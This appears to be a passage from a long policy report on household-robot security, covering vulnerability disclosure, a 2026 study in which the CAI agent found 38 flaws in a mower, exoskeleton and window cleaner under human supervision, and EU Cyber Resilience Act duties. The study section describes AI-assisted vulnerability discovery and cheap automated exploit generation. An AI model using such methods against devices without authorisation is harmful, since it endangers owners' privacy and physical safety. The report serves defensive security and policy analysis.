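Missing evidence probably doesn't explain the whole gap between robots and AI software. To reach 90%, robot makers would need to have fixed about 230 of the 255 flaws, including 103 of the 128 unconfirmed ones, or four in five. Some fixes may have gone unconfirmed because robot firmware is usually private, whereas much AI software is open source and anyone can see the corrected code. But companies normally want customers to install new firmware, so they have a reason to announce it. The true share for robots is probably above half but well below 90%.

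Even a confirmed fix may not have reached every robot.

### Three robots and an AI agent

The database may also lack the 38 vulnerabilities that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published in March 2026, because they chose not to seek CVE numbers. The lead authors' company, Alias Robotics, is a CVE Numbering Authority and might have been able to issue the numbers itself, although a scorecard on GCVE (2020) shows that it had issued none in the previous 180 days.

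The study tested a Hookii robot mower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton and a HOBOT window cleaner. For each one, the team gave an AI agent called CAI the product's name and access to the machine, but no documentation or earlier research. The agent looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, helped produce a working demonstration. Human operators guided the process throughout and intervened for safety when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud servers.

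The authors rated the severity of the findings themselves:

| Product | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii mower | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| All three | 16 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 38 |

The total of 38 is somewhat generous. Two HOBOT entries concern data protection and have no CVSS score. The team found two Hypershell flaws by reading code and did not confirm them with a working attack. It saw one HOBOT flaw once but could not reproduce it, and it inferred another from a chip's usual settings. Excluding those six leaves 32, which is still a lot for three consumer products, even though some entries overlap. For instance, two Hookii entries largely describe the same unencrypted connection.

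The team says it reported every flaw to the manufacturers before publication. Hypershell refused to deal with such reports. The paper mentions no reply from Hookii or HOBOT and no completed fix, and it gives no dates for the reports. The mower's logs show that the team was still gathering evidence on or after 29 December 2025, and the paper came out on 9 March 2026, so Hookii had at most 70 days to address anything the team found at that stage.

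IOActive, whose researcher co-wrote the study, compares this with its 2017 robot research, when four of six manufacturers responded. Two promised fixes but never delivered them, and one flaw took more than a year to patch. IOActive concludes that the industry's relationship with researchers has not materially improved. Three more companies are weak evidence for that, and both Ecovacs and Unitree have handled later reports better than their first ones.

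### Does expertise still protect robots?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that "anyone with access to state-of-the-art GenAI tools" can now find and exploit robots' flaws. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion because Alias Robotics develops CAI and a defensive product called the Robot Immune System, which the paper proposes upgrading with AI. IOActive's article ends by offering the company's security assessments.

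The paper's evidence on speed is weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract says that finding these flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research, but the paper itself compares about seven hours with CAI to an estimated 33 hours for several specialists sharing the work. The paper acknowledges that these timings are not controlled measurements. It also reports that a separate human team examined the Hypershell in about five hours and got similar results.

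The study did not test whether a beginner could do the same. Security specialists wrote it, including Olivier Laflamme, who later found UniBLEed. A proper test would give the agent to people with no security training and count how many real flaws they found. The three products were also easy targets that took little expertise to break into, with or without AI, because each accepted important commands or connections without properly checking who they came from.

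Other evidence makes the claim more believable. Sammy Azdoufal was not a security researcher when he gained access to thousands of DJI vacuums with the help of an AI coding assistant. The tools have also improved since the study. Modern Robotics reports that in December 2026 Anthropic showed its Claude models finding, without hints, 11 of 21 previously known software bugs. The models also found more than a hundred new bugs in one part of Linux, the operating system that many robots use.

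Good protection still makes a difference. VicOne reports that 16 teams attempted its robot-security challenges at DEF CON in August 2026. Between them, they solved nearly all the core challenges, but no team solved an advanced one involving cryptography and firmware. Attackers' lack of expertise no longer protects a robot with basic flaws, but the evidence doesn't show that a beginner with an AI agent can break into a well-protected one.

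### More reports than a small company can check

AI has made flaws easier to find, but someone at the manufacturer still has to triage each one. The 38 findings took about seven hours to produce. If triage took one working day per report, an engineer would need nearly eight weeks to get through them. Weak reports take time too, including ones about flaws that turn out not to exist.

A backlog can then outlast a disclosure deadline. If a company receives 30 reports a month and can check only 20, it will have 60 unread reports after six months, and a new one will wait three months before anyone opens it. Under a 90-day deadline, the finder could publish before triage begins. Sorting reports by severity can reduce this risk, but someone has to look at them first.

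These numbers are only an illustration, and there are no public figures on how many AI-assisted reports robot makers receive. But Laflamme did find Unitree's security team badly overstretched in 2025. Other companies have no security team. Open Robotics' *REP 2006*, a security policy for the widely used robot software ROS, covers cases where people find flaws in a product before its manufacturer has a reporting programme. Open Robotics offers to help them reach the right company, but only on a "best-effort basis".

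AI could also speed up triage by reproducing flaws and grouping duplicate reports. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call for systems that do this. Such systems would help a company like Unitree, which reads its reports, much more than one like Hypershell, which refuses them.

### Several finders and a shorter secret

Easier discovery also makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. If k people search independently and each has a probability q of finding it before the fix, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 5%, that chance is about 10% for two searchers and 64% for 20. People using the same AI model are not fully independent, because a flaw that is easy for the model to find will be easy for all of them.

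This weakens the case for a long private period, because secrecy protects owners only while no attacker knows about the flaw. Several finders may also set different deadlines, and the manufacturer then has only until the earliest publication date to fix the flaw. Two researchers' findings about related Yarbo flaws became public five weeks apart in 2026, though there is no sign that AI caused the overlap.

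There are therefore reasons both to shorten and to extend the customary 90-day disclosure deadline. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* adopted that deadline for robot flaws in 2019, partly to make manufacturers respond faster. Project Zero and Anthropic are shortening theirs. But an overloaded manufacturer needs more time, and publishing a flaw before it is fixed has become more dangerous. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which AI systems turned published CVE records into working attacks for an average of $2.77 each.

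Ninety days now looks too long to allow for fixing most flaws in a manufacturer's own cloud. Firmware fixes are harder to speed up, especially when a company has to test them on a dozen models. For a serious firmware flaw, finders could ask for a public warning within 30 days and hold back the technical details for longer. Owners could then switch off Bluetooth or disconnect the robot until a fix is available.

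Even a vague warning might give an attacker with an AI agent somewhere to look. But withholding the warning from owners provides little protection if the attacker can find a flaw knowing only the product's name.

### Testing before sale

Manufacturers can use the same tools, and unlike outsiders, they have the source code and design documents and can test their own servers without breaking into anyone else's. If they find a flaw before the first robot ships, they can correct the software once and no owner has to install a patch. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend AI-assisted testing before deployment for this reason. If testing three products really took only seven hours, the search would cost very little compared with developing a robot.

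Other tools can help developers test the physical effects of attacks. In August 2026, VicOne released a free extension for Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. Developers can use it to check whether an attack would make a robot leave its task or exceed its operating limits, without endangering a real machine or home. VicOne advises testing the whole system instead of assessing each vulnerability in isolation, according to The Robot Report. That approach would have suited Shark's vacuums, where a cloud flaw combined with a weakness in the robots themselves. However, simulating only the robot would be unlikely to reveal a permission error on the company's servers.

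One round of AI testing will also miss some bugs. The Claude models in Anthropic's demonstration missed ten of the 21 known bugs, and an attacker may need only one. A manufacturer would have to repeat the tests after each update and whenever better models came out. Testing new products doesn't help people who already own a vulnerable robot. For them, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose an AI agent that writes, checks and installs fixes by itself, but their study did not test one. On a machine with blades or legs, a faulty automatic patch could injure someone.

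The larger obstacle may be that some companies don't look for flaws. After its 2017 research, IOActive recommended encryption, proper authentication, secure default settings and a channel for vulnerability reports. It says none of the three products in the 2026 study had these basic controls. Hypershell did not need AI to find most of its flaws, since a human team had found them in about five hours.

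## The EU duty to report exploited flaws

Hypershell could turn researchers away because coordinated disclosure depends mostly on a company's goodwill. Since 11 September 2026, however, EU law has required manufacturers that learn attackers are using a flaw in their product to alert the authorities within 24 hours and to inform the affected users. This duty is in Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Most of the CRA's other rules apply from 11 December 2027.

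### Robots, apps and servers

The CRA covers any "product with digital elements", meaning "a software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions", if people can be expected to connect it to a device or network. A window cleaner that uses only Bluetooth qualifies. Its phone app does too, because the European Commission treats software that an owner needs to operate a device as part of the product. The Commission took that position in a March draft of its *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) and adopted the final version on 27 July. A care robot sold as a medical device would fall outside the CRA because the EU has separate rules for medical devices.

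The reporting duty also covers robots already on sale or in people's homes, including discontinued models still in use. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, limits this to older products "currently available on the EU market", but the regulation has no such limit. Manufacturers may not have to fix these older robots, however. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), the CRA requires only reporting for products placed on the market before 11 December 2027, partly because a company may no longer have the tools or staff to work on old software. An owner could therefore learn that attackers are using a flaw that the manufacturer will not fix.

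The manufacturer's cloud counts as part of the robot if the manufacturer is responsible for the design of the software and the robot needs the service for at least one of its functions. The recitals, the explanatory notes that open the regulation, give the example of a cloud service that lets people control smart-home devices remotely. DJI's message servers fit that description. SharkNinja rented its servers from Amazon but set the faulty permissions itself, so they probably count too. The platform behind the HOBOT window cleaner is harder to classify because another firm, Gizwits, runs it. If HOBOT isn't responsible for how Gizwits designs it, the platform doesn't count.

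Yarbo's relay server might not count as part of the product, because a mower can mow without remote support. But the support channel's software and the shared password were on the robot, which clearly does count. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, the Commission also doesn't count the servers that distribute security updates as part of the product. An attack on those servers can still be reportable as a severe incident.

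### What triggers a report

Manufacturers must report two kinds of event. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" in a system without the owner's permission. Publishing a flaw, even with attack code, does not by itself meet this test.

The second is a severe incident, an event that harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect "sensitive or important data or functions". An event also counts if it leads, or could lead, to malicious code running on the product or the user's network. The event need not be malicious, since the manufacturer only has to state whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The recitals describe a narrower kind of event, one that disrupts the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance and so puts users at greater risk. Their example is an attacker who inserts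 malicious code into the channel for security updates. For home robots this could be worse than any of the cases so far, because a single bad update could reach every machine.

The deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. Under the draft guidance, a company that gets a tip from a customer, researcher or journalist must assess it immediately, and counts as aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty". The final guidance keeps this test, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. Neither version sets a time limit for the assessment, so a slow company can delay the start of the deadlines, although it would have to justify the delay if an authority asked.

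A company can also avoid becoming aware of an attack by not looking for one. In its FAQs, the European Commission lists server monitoring and reports from outsiders as ways a manufacturer might learn of an attack, but adds that the reporting duty does not require anyone to monitor these channels. DJI found a few connections it couldn't explain when it searched its records, whereas a competitor that didn't search would have had no such findings to assess.

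### The deadlines, worked through

Suppose a vacuum maker becomes aware on Monday at 09:00 that attackers are watching customers through its robots' cameras. It must send an early warning by Tuesday at 09:00, listing the EU countries where it knows the robot is on sale. By Thursday at 09:00 it must send a full notification that describes in general terms the flaw, the attack and what the company and its customers can do about it. If a fix becomes available on day 20, the final report is due by day 34 and must cover the flaw's severity and effects, the details of the fix and anything the company knows about the attackers.

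For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due one month after the company submits the full notification, whether or not it has fixed anything. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or some other protective measure becomes available, however long that takes. Unitree told the researchers who found UniPwn that a fix might take years. If attackers had been using that flaw, the final report might not have been due for years. The authorities can ask for progress reports in the meantime.

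The manufacturer files its report once, on the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The report goes to ENISA and one country's computer security incident response team (CSIRT) at the same time. That country is normally where the company makes most of its product security decisions or, if no EU country fits, where it has its largest EU office. If the company has no EU office, the report goes to the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, the country of its main importer, then its main distributor, then most of its users. The national team then forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the robot is on sale and gives the authorities that enforce product rules the information they need.

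Robots contain many bought-in parts, and an exploited flaw in one of them can require several reports. The robot maker must report the flaw if attackers can use it against the robot; otherwise, reporting is optional for that maker. A part manufacturer that also sells the part separately must report the flaw too. A flaw in one Bluetooth module could therefore lead to reports from a dozen brands, which would give the authorities a much better idea of how widespread the problem is than any one company has.

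### Telling owners

The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and any steps they can take to protect themselves. Article 14 sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer does not tell users "in a timely manner", the national team may do so itself. According to the draft guidance, manufacturers can share technical details only with the customers concerned, especially where publishing them would help attackers.

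A manufacturer can still warn households while giving attackers almost no useful information. For example, it could say, "Strangers may be able to see through your vacuum's camera, so switch it off until you have installed the update." Strangers hijacked Daniel Swenson's Ecovacs vacuum in 2024, and he says he never heard about the PIN flaw. If the intruders used that flaw, Article 14 would have required Ecovacs to tell him.

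Manufacturers must report an attack to authorities within a day, but they have no fixed deadline for telling users. This is a weakness because users, unlike the authorities, can switch off the robot.

### Would the five manufacturers have had to report?

None of them had to report the events described under their names. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company need not report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026. The age of the flaw makes no difference. If Ecovacs learned tomorrow that someone was using the 2023 PIN flaw on an unpatched vacuum, it would have 24 hours to send a warning.

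Researchers carried out most of the known intrusions. If Article 14 had applied all along and each company had sold the affected robots in the EU, its effect would therefore have depended largely on how the law treats intrusions by researchers.

A demonstration with the owner's consent clearly does not count as exploitation. Sean Kelly, for example, agreed to let ABC News take over his vacuum. Sammy Azdoufal and Andreas Makris cannot rely on consent, because they collected data from thousands of robots without the owners' knowledge. But the definition requires a malicious actor as well as a lack of permission. The recitals exempt flaws found "with no malicious intent" during good-faith testing or disclosure, and the Commission's FAQs apply this to ethical hackers who report a flaw that nobody has yet used maliciously.

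The CRA does not define "malicious actor" or "good faith", and recitals only help to interpret a law. A court could decide that someone who spent weeks browsing strangers' floor plans had gone beyond good-faith testing. The manufacturer makes the first judgement, and it has an incentive to accept the researcher's good faith, because doing so may spare it a report that it would have to file if it called the researcher malicious. SharkNinja or Yarbo would then find it awkward to threaten the researcher with legal action as an intruder.

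| Case | Known use of the flaw | Actively exploited? | Severe incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs, May 2024 | Strangers watched and abused owners | Probably | Arguable |
| Unitree, 2025 and 2026 | Researchers' tests | No | No |
| DJI, 2026 | A customer read data from thousands of homes | Not on the public evidence | Arguable |
| Shark, 2026 | A researcher observed other people's robots and controlled his own | No | Arguable, but weaker |
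| Yarbo, 2026 | A researcher drove robots and read owners' data | No | Arguable |

Ecovacs is the only one of the five with good public evidence of malice. The company suggested that the intruders had simply used reused passwords. That alone would not have involved a product flaw to report, but the intruders probably also got around the PIN check. The recitals list weaknesses in "identification and authentication functions" as examples of flaws that attackers exploit, and a PIN that only the app checks is a clear case. The victims lived in the United States, but this would not have mattered because the definition does not restrict where the exploitation must happen.

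Ecovacs could have disagreed. The company, not Swenson or the researchers, had to reach a reasonable degree of certainty, and CISA still recorded no active exploitation of the PIN flaw eight months later. A manufacturer that believed its own explanation might never have filed a report.

DJI's case is the next closest to requiring a report. Under the draft guidance, the company would have had to assess its few unexplained connections immediately and file a report if any of them proved malicious.

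The severe-incident rule could cover more of these cases. Article 14 does not require malice for an incident, and Azdoufal's access plainly affected the confidentiality of people's floor plans, as Makris's did with Yarbo owners' Wi-Fi passwords. Yarbo also fits the narrower description in the recitals better than the others do, because Makris got in through the company's own maintenance channel. But if every successful test by a researcher were a severe incident, the exemption for good-faith research would mean very little, so the narrower reading seems more likely to prevail.

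On that reading, one of the five cases would probably have required a report, or two if Yarbo's maintenance channel counts. On the broadest reading, four would have. Unitree would have had nothing to report on any reading, even while it left UniPwn open after the attack code was public. Article 14 requires companies to report attacks, so it does little about a company that neglects a dangerous flaw not yet known to have been exploited.

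Outsiders can fill part of that gap. Anyone may report a flaw to a national team, and if the report concerns active exploitation, the team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. A researcher or owner whose emails go unanswered can use this route to make sure the company knows, and the company would then find it hard to argue that it had been unaware.

### Should authorities hold details of unpatched flaws?

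The full notification is due within 72 hours, when most firmware flaws will still be unpatched. Critics can object that the duty gathers information about exploitable flaws in one place and then spreads it among as many as 27 national teams, ENISA and the market authorities, any of which could leak it or be hacked. A government could also use a reported flaw for spying, and a robot with a camera and a map of the home would be an attractive target. Articles 14 to 17, which set out the reporting system, do not expressly forbid such use.

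The regulation limits how widely notifications circulate. A national team can delay passing on a notification for as long as is strictly necessary, for example while the finder and the manufacturer coordinate disclosure. It must tell ENISA why it is delaying and when it expects to share the details. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting dates the detailed rules for such delays to 11 December 2025, and ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* identifies them as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881. Where no fix or workaround exists, the authorities must share information only with those who need to know.

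ENISA can also receive less information if attackers have used the flaw in only one EU country, if sharing the details would harm that country's essential interests, or if spreading them would create an imminent and serious risk. The manufacturer must claim one of these grounds in its 72-hour notification. ENISA then gets only general information about the product and the attack until the national team releases the rest.

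Even with these safeguards, a manufacturer must report an exploited flaw to the first national team. The company can ask that team to delay sharing the report, but the team decides. The safeguards reduce the number of people who know about the flaw, but they would not stop a government that wanted to misuse the information it received.

Even so, the case for reporting is stronger. At least one attacker already knows about the flaw, so secrecy has lost much of its value. The notification also needs to describe only the general nature of the flaw, not how to exploit it. An attacker who learned that "the robot mishandles a Bluetooth message" would still have work to do, even with AI, though much less would remain after learning that "every robot has the same administrator password." The objection would be much stronger against a duty to report every unpatched flaw, including those known only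 to the finder and the manufacturer.

### The platform's first months

Six days before the duty began, the reporting platform still had no public web address, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026). It opened on time, but with several parts missing. Companies had to write every report in English and enter it by hand, because the platform had no connection for automated filing. It also could not accept voluntary reports, so researchers and owners had to contact a national team directly. The first version was supposed to include voluntary reporting under ENISA's tender for the project, which was worth up to €11 million over four years.

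Because of one fault, the platform set the due date of the full notification at 48 hours after the early warning instead of 72 hours after the manufacturer became aware of the exploited flaw. If the vacuum maker in the earlier example had sent its early warning promptly, at 11:00 on Monday, the platform would have shown the next report as due on Wednesday at 11:00. The legal deadline was 22 hours later. NCSC Ireland repeats the 48-hour rule in its instructions. The error is harmless for a company that knows the law, but a company that relies on the platform's date has less time the sooner it sends its early warning.

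If the platform goes down, manufacturers should wait and file when it returns. Ireland accepts urgent alerts by email once ENISA has declared an outage, but an email does not satisfy the reporting duty. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page lists an upgrade to version 1.3 on 4 November but doesn't state whether it corrected the deadline counter.

That page also does not give the number of reports received, and the regulation does not provide for a public register. ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028. ENISA will add fixed flaws to the European vulnerability database, but only if the manufacturer agrees. A buyer comparing two robot vacuums therefore cannot look up whether either company has reported an attack.

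### Fines and possible changes

A company that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €600 million. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was and how big the company is. Small companies, including many robot start-ups, cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can be fined for missing the later ones. Filing a report does not in itself increase a manufacturer's liability.

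The CRA's fines may not be available yet. ComplexDiscovery notes that the article on penalties is not among the parts of the CRA that took effect early, so on a plain reading it applies only from 11 December 2027. No authority has confirmed this. If it is correct, manufacturers have had a legal duty to report since September, but the CRA's fines will not back it for the first 15 months. Large companies will probably comply anyway, because they would be embarrassed if an attack they had hidden later came to light, but a little-known brand that sells through online marketplaces has less reputation to lose.

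From 11 December 2027, reporting duties will also apply to organisations that maintain open-source software for commercial use, although these organisations are exempt from the fines. They could include the group behind ROS, the software that many robots run on.

The Commission's guidance of July 2026 left the deadlines unchanged. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included a single entry point for incident reports under several laws. This would help a robot maker whose customers' video has leaked, because it may have to report the same event under data-protection law as well. By 11 September 2028 the Commission must assess how well the reporting platform works and whether delays by national teams are keeping reports from other countries that need them.

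## The EU duty to ship secure robots and keep patching them

The reporting duty would not have made Unitree fix UniPwn, because there was no known attack to report. From 11 December 2027, Article 13 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the CRA, will also cover flaws that nobody has yet exploited. It will require manufacturers to sell robots without known exploitable flaws and to fix new ones for a set period, usually at least five years. Annex I gives the details, with one part on the product and another on how the company handles vulnerabilities.

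### Security on the day of sale

A flaw is exploitable if an attacker could effectively use it "under practical operational conditions". An attack that works only with laboratory equipment might not meet that test. The Ecovacs Bluetooth flaw would have met it, since a reporter used it from a park. If the rule had applied in December 2023, then once Ecovacs confirmed Giese's report, it would have had to repair the affected models or stop selling them in the EU.

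The CRA doesn't define "known", and a manufacturer that never looks for flaws will know of fewer. But the CRA also requires manufacturers to assess security risks while designing a robot and to test it regularly afterwards, which makes it harder to avoid finding flaws.

A robot's software can also become outdated while the robot is still in its box. Suppose a company packs a vacuum in March, a researcher publishes a flaw in June, and the company first supplies the vacuum to a shop in September. Under the recitals, each individual robot should have every available security patch when it enters the market. But under Article 6, a product is assessed on the assumption that the necessary updates are installed, so a manufacturer could argue that a compulsory update during set-up is enough. That seems reasonable if the robot does nothing else until the update has finished.

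Annex I also lists properties that a robot must have wherever the manufacturer's risk assessment finds them applicable. Many faults in the earlier cases match one of them:

| Requirement | Earlier fault |
|---|---|
| Secure settings by default | Yarbo's robots all had the same administrator password |
| Protection from unauthorised access | DJI's and SharkNinja's servers did not check who owned a robot |
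| Confidential data | Shark vacuums stored the Wi-Fi password unencrypted |
| Protection of commands and software from tampering | The HOBOT window cleaner accepted firmware without checking its signature |
| Few openings for attack | Some Ecovacs models kept Bluetooth on all the time |
| Records of access to data and functions | Yarbo had yet to introduce logging of its staff's remote sessions |

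Owners must also be able to reset the robot and permanently delete their data, which matters when they sell a machine that holds a map of their home.

Manufacturers decide which requirements apply, but according to Orrick, the Commission tells them in its final guidance to measure risks against the level of security the law demands, not their own tolerance for risk or the cost of a fix. If no available measure is good enough, the company may have to change the robot's design, functions or intended purpose. The risk assessment must also cover users' health and safety, so a mower company can't treat a hijacked mower as purely a data problem.

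### Handling flaws after the sale

Manufacturers must keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a robot's software. If someone finds a flaw in widely used Bluetooth software, a company with a good list can quickly see which of its vacuums use that software. But the list only has to cover "top-level dependencies", the components that the robot's software uses directly, so it might omit a flawed component that one of those relies on. Companies also don't have to publish the list.

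A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a supplier's part must tell the supplier, fix the flaw in its own robot and share any fix it has developed. It can no longer dismiss a report at triage on the grounds that the flaw is in another company's component.

Hypershell's refusal to accept vulnerability reports would break these rules for any product it placed on the EU market after the start date. Every manufacturer must enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, provide an address for reports, and give users a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools. But neither Article 13 nor Annex I limits what a policy can demand of researchers. SharkNinja and Yarbo could argue that their policies already comply, even though those policies withhold legal protection from people who publish unpatched flaws without permission. The recitals only encourage EU countries to protect researchers from prosecution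 and civil claims.

The CRA requires manufacturers to fix flaws "without delay", taking account of the risk, but sets no number of days. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, argues that a company doesn't have to patch every flaw. In its examples, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a smart-home hub may need an immediate patch, but the company need only document a router bug that nobody can exploit. On that reading, SharkNinja would struggle to justify taking 141 days to narrow the permissions on its own cloud account, and Unitree would find it even harder to defend its estimate that fixing UniPwn could take years.

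Manufacturers must provide security updates free to consumers, with a message explaining what to do. Where technically feasible, they must supply these updates separately from feature updates, so that an owner doesn't have to accept a redesigned app to get a security fix.

Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and effects, and the products affected. It can wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would do more harm than good. The duty to publish could fill some gaps in the public record of cloud flaws, since the CRA treats many manufacturers' servers as part of the product. But the duty starts when a "security update" is available, and a company might argue that a change on its own server is not one.

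Orrick explains that under the final guidance, manufacturers must also review whether new threats call for different tests, rather than mechanically repeating the same ones, and must test riskier products more often. A robot maker that still relied on its 2027 tests after attackers had gained much better AI tools would probably not meet these requirements.

### Automatic updates and the right to refuse them

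Annex I requires automatic security updates to be on by default where applicable. Owners must be notified of available updates and be able to postpone them. They must also have a clear and easy way to turn automatic updates off, and the instructions must explain how.

Patches install automatically by default. Owners who want to read about each update first can switch off automatic installation, but the manufacturer must still tell them about flaws and offer the fixes promptly. The recitals also mention letting users approve an update as the final step. Approval works better as an optional setting, because if every update required it, a family that ignored the messages would stay exposed.

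The option to postpone an update is especially useful on a robot, because new firmware often requires a restart. A humanoid shouldn't restart while carrying a pan of hot water, and a window-cleaning robot shouldn't restart while clinging to the glass. The CRA requires installation "within an appropriate timeframe" but has no specific rule about what the robot may be doing when the update is installed. A sensible manufacturer would delay installation until the robot is on its dock.

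The recitals exempt products for which users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, such as equipment for professional networks. Unitree might claim this exemption for a G1 EDU in a university laboratory, but it would have a much weaker case for a Go2 in someone's home.

### How long support must last

The manufacturer sets the support period, which must reflect how long people can be expected to use the robot. It must consider users' reasonable expectations, the robot's nature and purpose, and any EU law on product lifetimes. It may also consider competitors' support periods and how long suppliers will support the main components. Support must last at least five years, or for the robot's expected life if that is shorter.

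This makes five years a minimum, and many robots should get more. Most people who spend $5,000 on a 91-kilogram mower would expect to use it for longer. The exception is narrow. The recitals cite a contact-tracing app that people need only during a pandemic, which is very different from a cheap vacuum. Humanoids are harder to judge because so few have been in homes long enough to wear out.

Companies still have an incentive to choose five years for every product. To discourage this, the CRA requires them to record their reasons for the support period they choose and show those reasons to the authorities on request. A group of national authorities will publish average support periods for different types of product, and the Commission can set a higher minimum for a type whose periods look too short.

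The European Commission's draft guidance treats each unit of a hardware product as entering the market separately, so a unit's support period should start when the manufacturer first supplies it, not when the model launches. Suppose a vacuum model goes on sale in January 2028. The manufacturer first supplies one vacuum to a shop in March 2030, and a customer buys it that June. If the support period is five years, it should run until at least March 2035, giving the customer four years and nine months of updates. Counting from the model's launch would end support in January 2033, two years and seven months after the purchase.

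The customer still loses the three months that the vacuum spent in the shop. A robot left in the shop for 18 months would come with only three and a half years of support. Buyers can check this because the manufacturer must clearly state, at the time of purchase, at least the month and year that support ends. Where technically feasible, the robot or its app must also notify the owner when support has ended.

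The manufacturer has to fix this model's flaws for much longer than five years. If it supplies the last unit in December 2031, it has to keep fixing them until December 2036, almost nine years after launch.

Each update must also stay available for ten years after its release or for the rest of the support period, whichever is longer. If the company releases a fix in February 2035, owners must be able to get it until February 2045. But they might not get fixes for flaws discovered after March 2035.

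The CRA's start date also applies to each unit separately. If one vacuum enters the market in November 2027 and an identical one in January 2028, the support duty will cover only the second. Both would probably get the same firmware, since the company would gain little by withholding it from the older machine. Orrick notes that new units of an old design must comply, although the company need not redesign a robot whose existing protections are adequate.

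### Which robots need outside testing

The CRA divides products into ordinary, "important" and "critical" ones, and splits important products into two classes. None of the critical categories resembles a household robot. Manufacturers can assess the compliance of ordinary products themselves. For a class I important product, the manufacturer can avoid outside assessment only if it has fully applied a recognised EU standard or an equivalent scheme. Otherwise, an approved independent organisation must examine the design or audit the company's quality system. Class II products, such as firewalls, always need an outside assessment or a suitable certificate.

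A product's class depends on its core functionality, meaning the main features that serve its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) gives the example of a smartphone, which contains an operating system and often a password manager but generally belongs to neither category. The regulation doesn't name any household robots, so the classes below are inferences from its definitions:

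| Robot | Likely class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum with a camera | Ordinary | Its core function is cleaning |
| Companion robot that acts on spoken requests | Important, class I | It works as a smart-home assistant |
| Internet-connected toy robot with a microphone or camera | Important, class I | It is a toy with social features |
| Humanoid for housework | Probably ordinary | No category covers general physical work |

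The vacuum could move into class I if its maker sold it mainly for home security. Security cameras are on the class I list, and Orrick notes that promotional material can help show what a product is for. An occasional patrol mode probably wouldn't be enough. But if the company sold that mode as a separate subscription, the software might count as a separate product and need its own classification.

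Companion robots vary more than the other types. A robot that answers questions and turns on the lights closely matches the definition of a virtual assistant. That definition covers products that respond to natural-language requests by providing access to other services or controlling connected devices at home. A robot pet that only purrs when stroked would be an ordinary product unless it was a connected toy.

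A humanoid might understand spoken requests and control the lights too. Its manufacturer could compare it to the smartphone, arguing that the assistant is only one part of a machine built mainly for physical work. That argument is probably right under the present definitions. Oddly, a smart speaker would then face stricter assessment than a 41-kilogram machine with arms and legs. The Commission can add categories of important product, and danger to users' health or safety is one of the criteria.

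How class I robots are assessed depends largely on standards that the EU has not yet officially recognised. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU had not cited any CRA standard in its Official Journal by 27 July 2026, and a standard doesn't count for this purpose until it is cited there. If no suitable standard has been cited by December 2027, makers of talking companion robots will probably need outside assessment. That would add cost and might delay new products, but it wouldn't guarantee security.

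### Radio, machinery and liability law

Household robots are already subject to some EU security rules. Since August 2025, after a one-year postponement, internet-connected radio equipment has had to meet requirements on preventing harm to networks, protecting personal data and reducing fraud. These requirements cover most robots with Wi-Fi, but equipment only has to meet them when it enters the market, and they don't set a support period. They also fit poorly with mistakes like DJI's, which was on a server rather than in the radio equipment. The CRA includes all these requirements, and according to its recitals, the Commission may repeal or amend the earlier rules to avoid duplication.

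The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect machinery against corruption, meaning interference with its software, data or connections, and to make control systems safe and reliable. It generally excludes domestic appliances covered by the EU's electrical or radio rules, so it probably matters more for mowers and humanoids than for vacuums. It can also require an outside assessment when a self-learning AI system performs a safety function. Some humanoids may therefore need independent testing even if the CRA treats them as ordinary products.

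The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would amend the Machinery Regulation in the areas of "digitalisation and common specifications". That description includes no new start date.

A manufacturer would have a compliance problem under both laws if a remote command could release its mower's emergency stop, as Makris says one can on Yarbo's. The CRA also lets authorities act against a robot, including by ordering a recall, if it meets all of the CRA's requirements but still presents a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers people's health or safety.

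The new Product Liability Directive takes effect on 9 December 2026 and covers products that enter the market after that date. EU countries must put it into national law. It allows a person injured by a defective product to claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. According to the CRA's recitals, a manufacturer could be liable if a lack of security updates made the product defective and that defect caused the damage.

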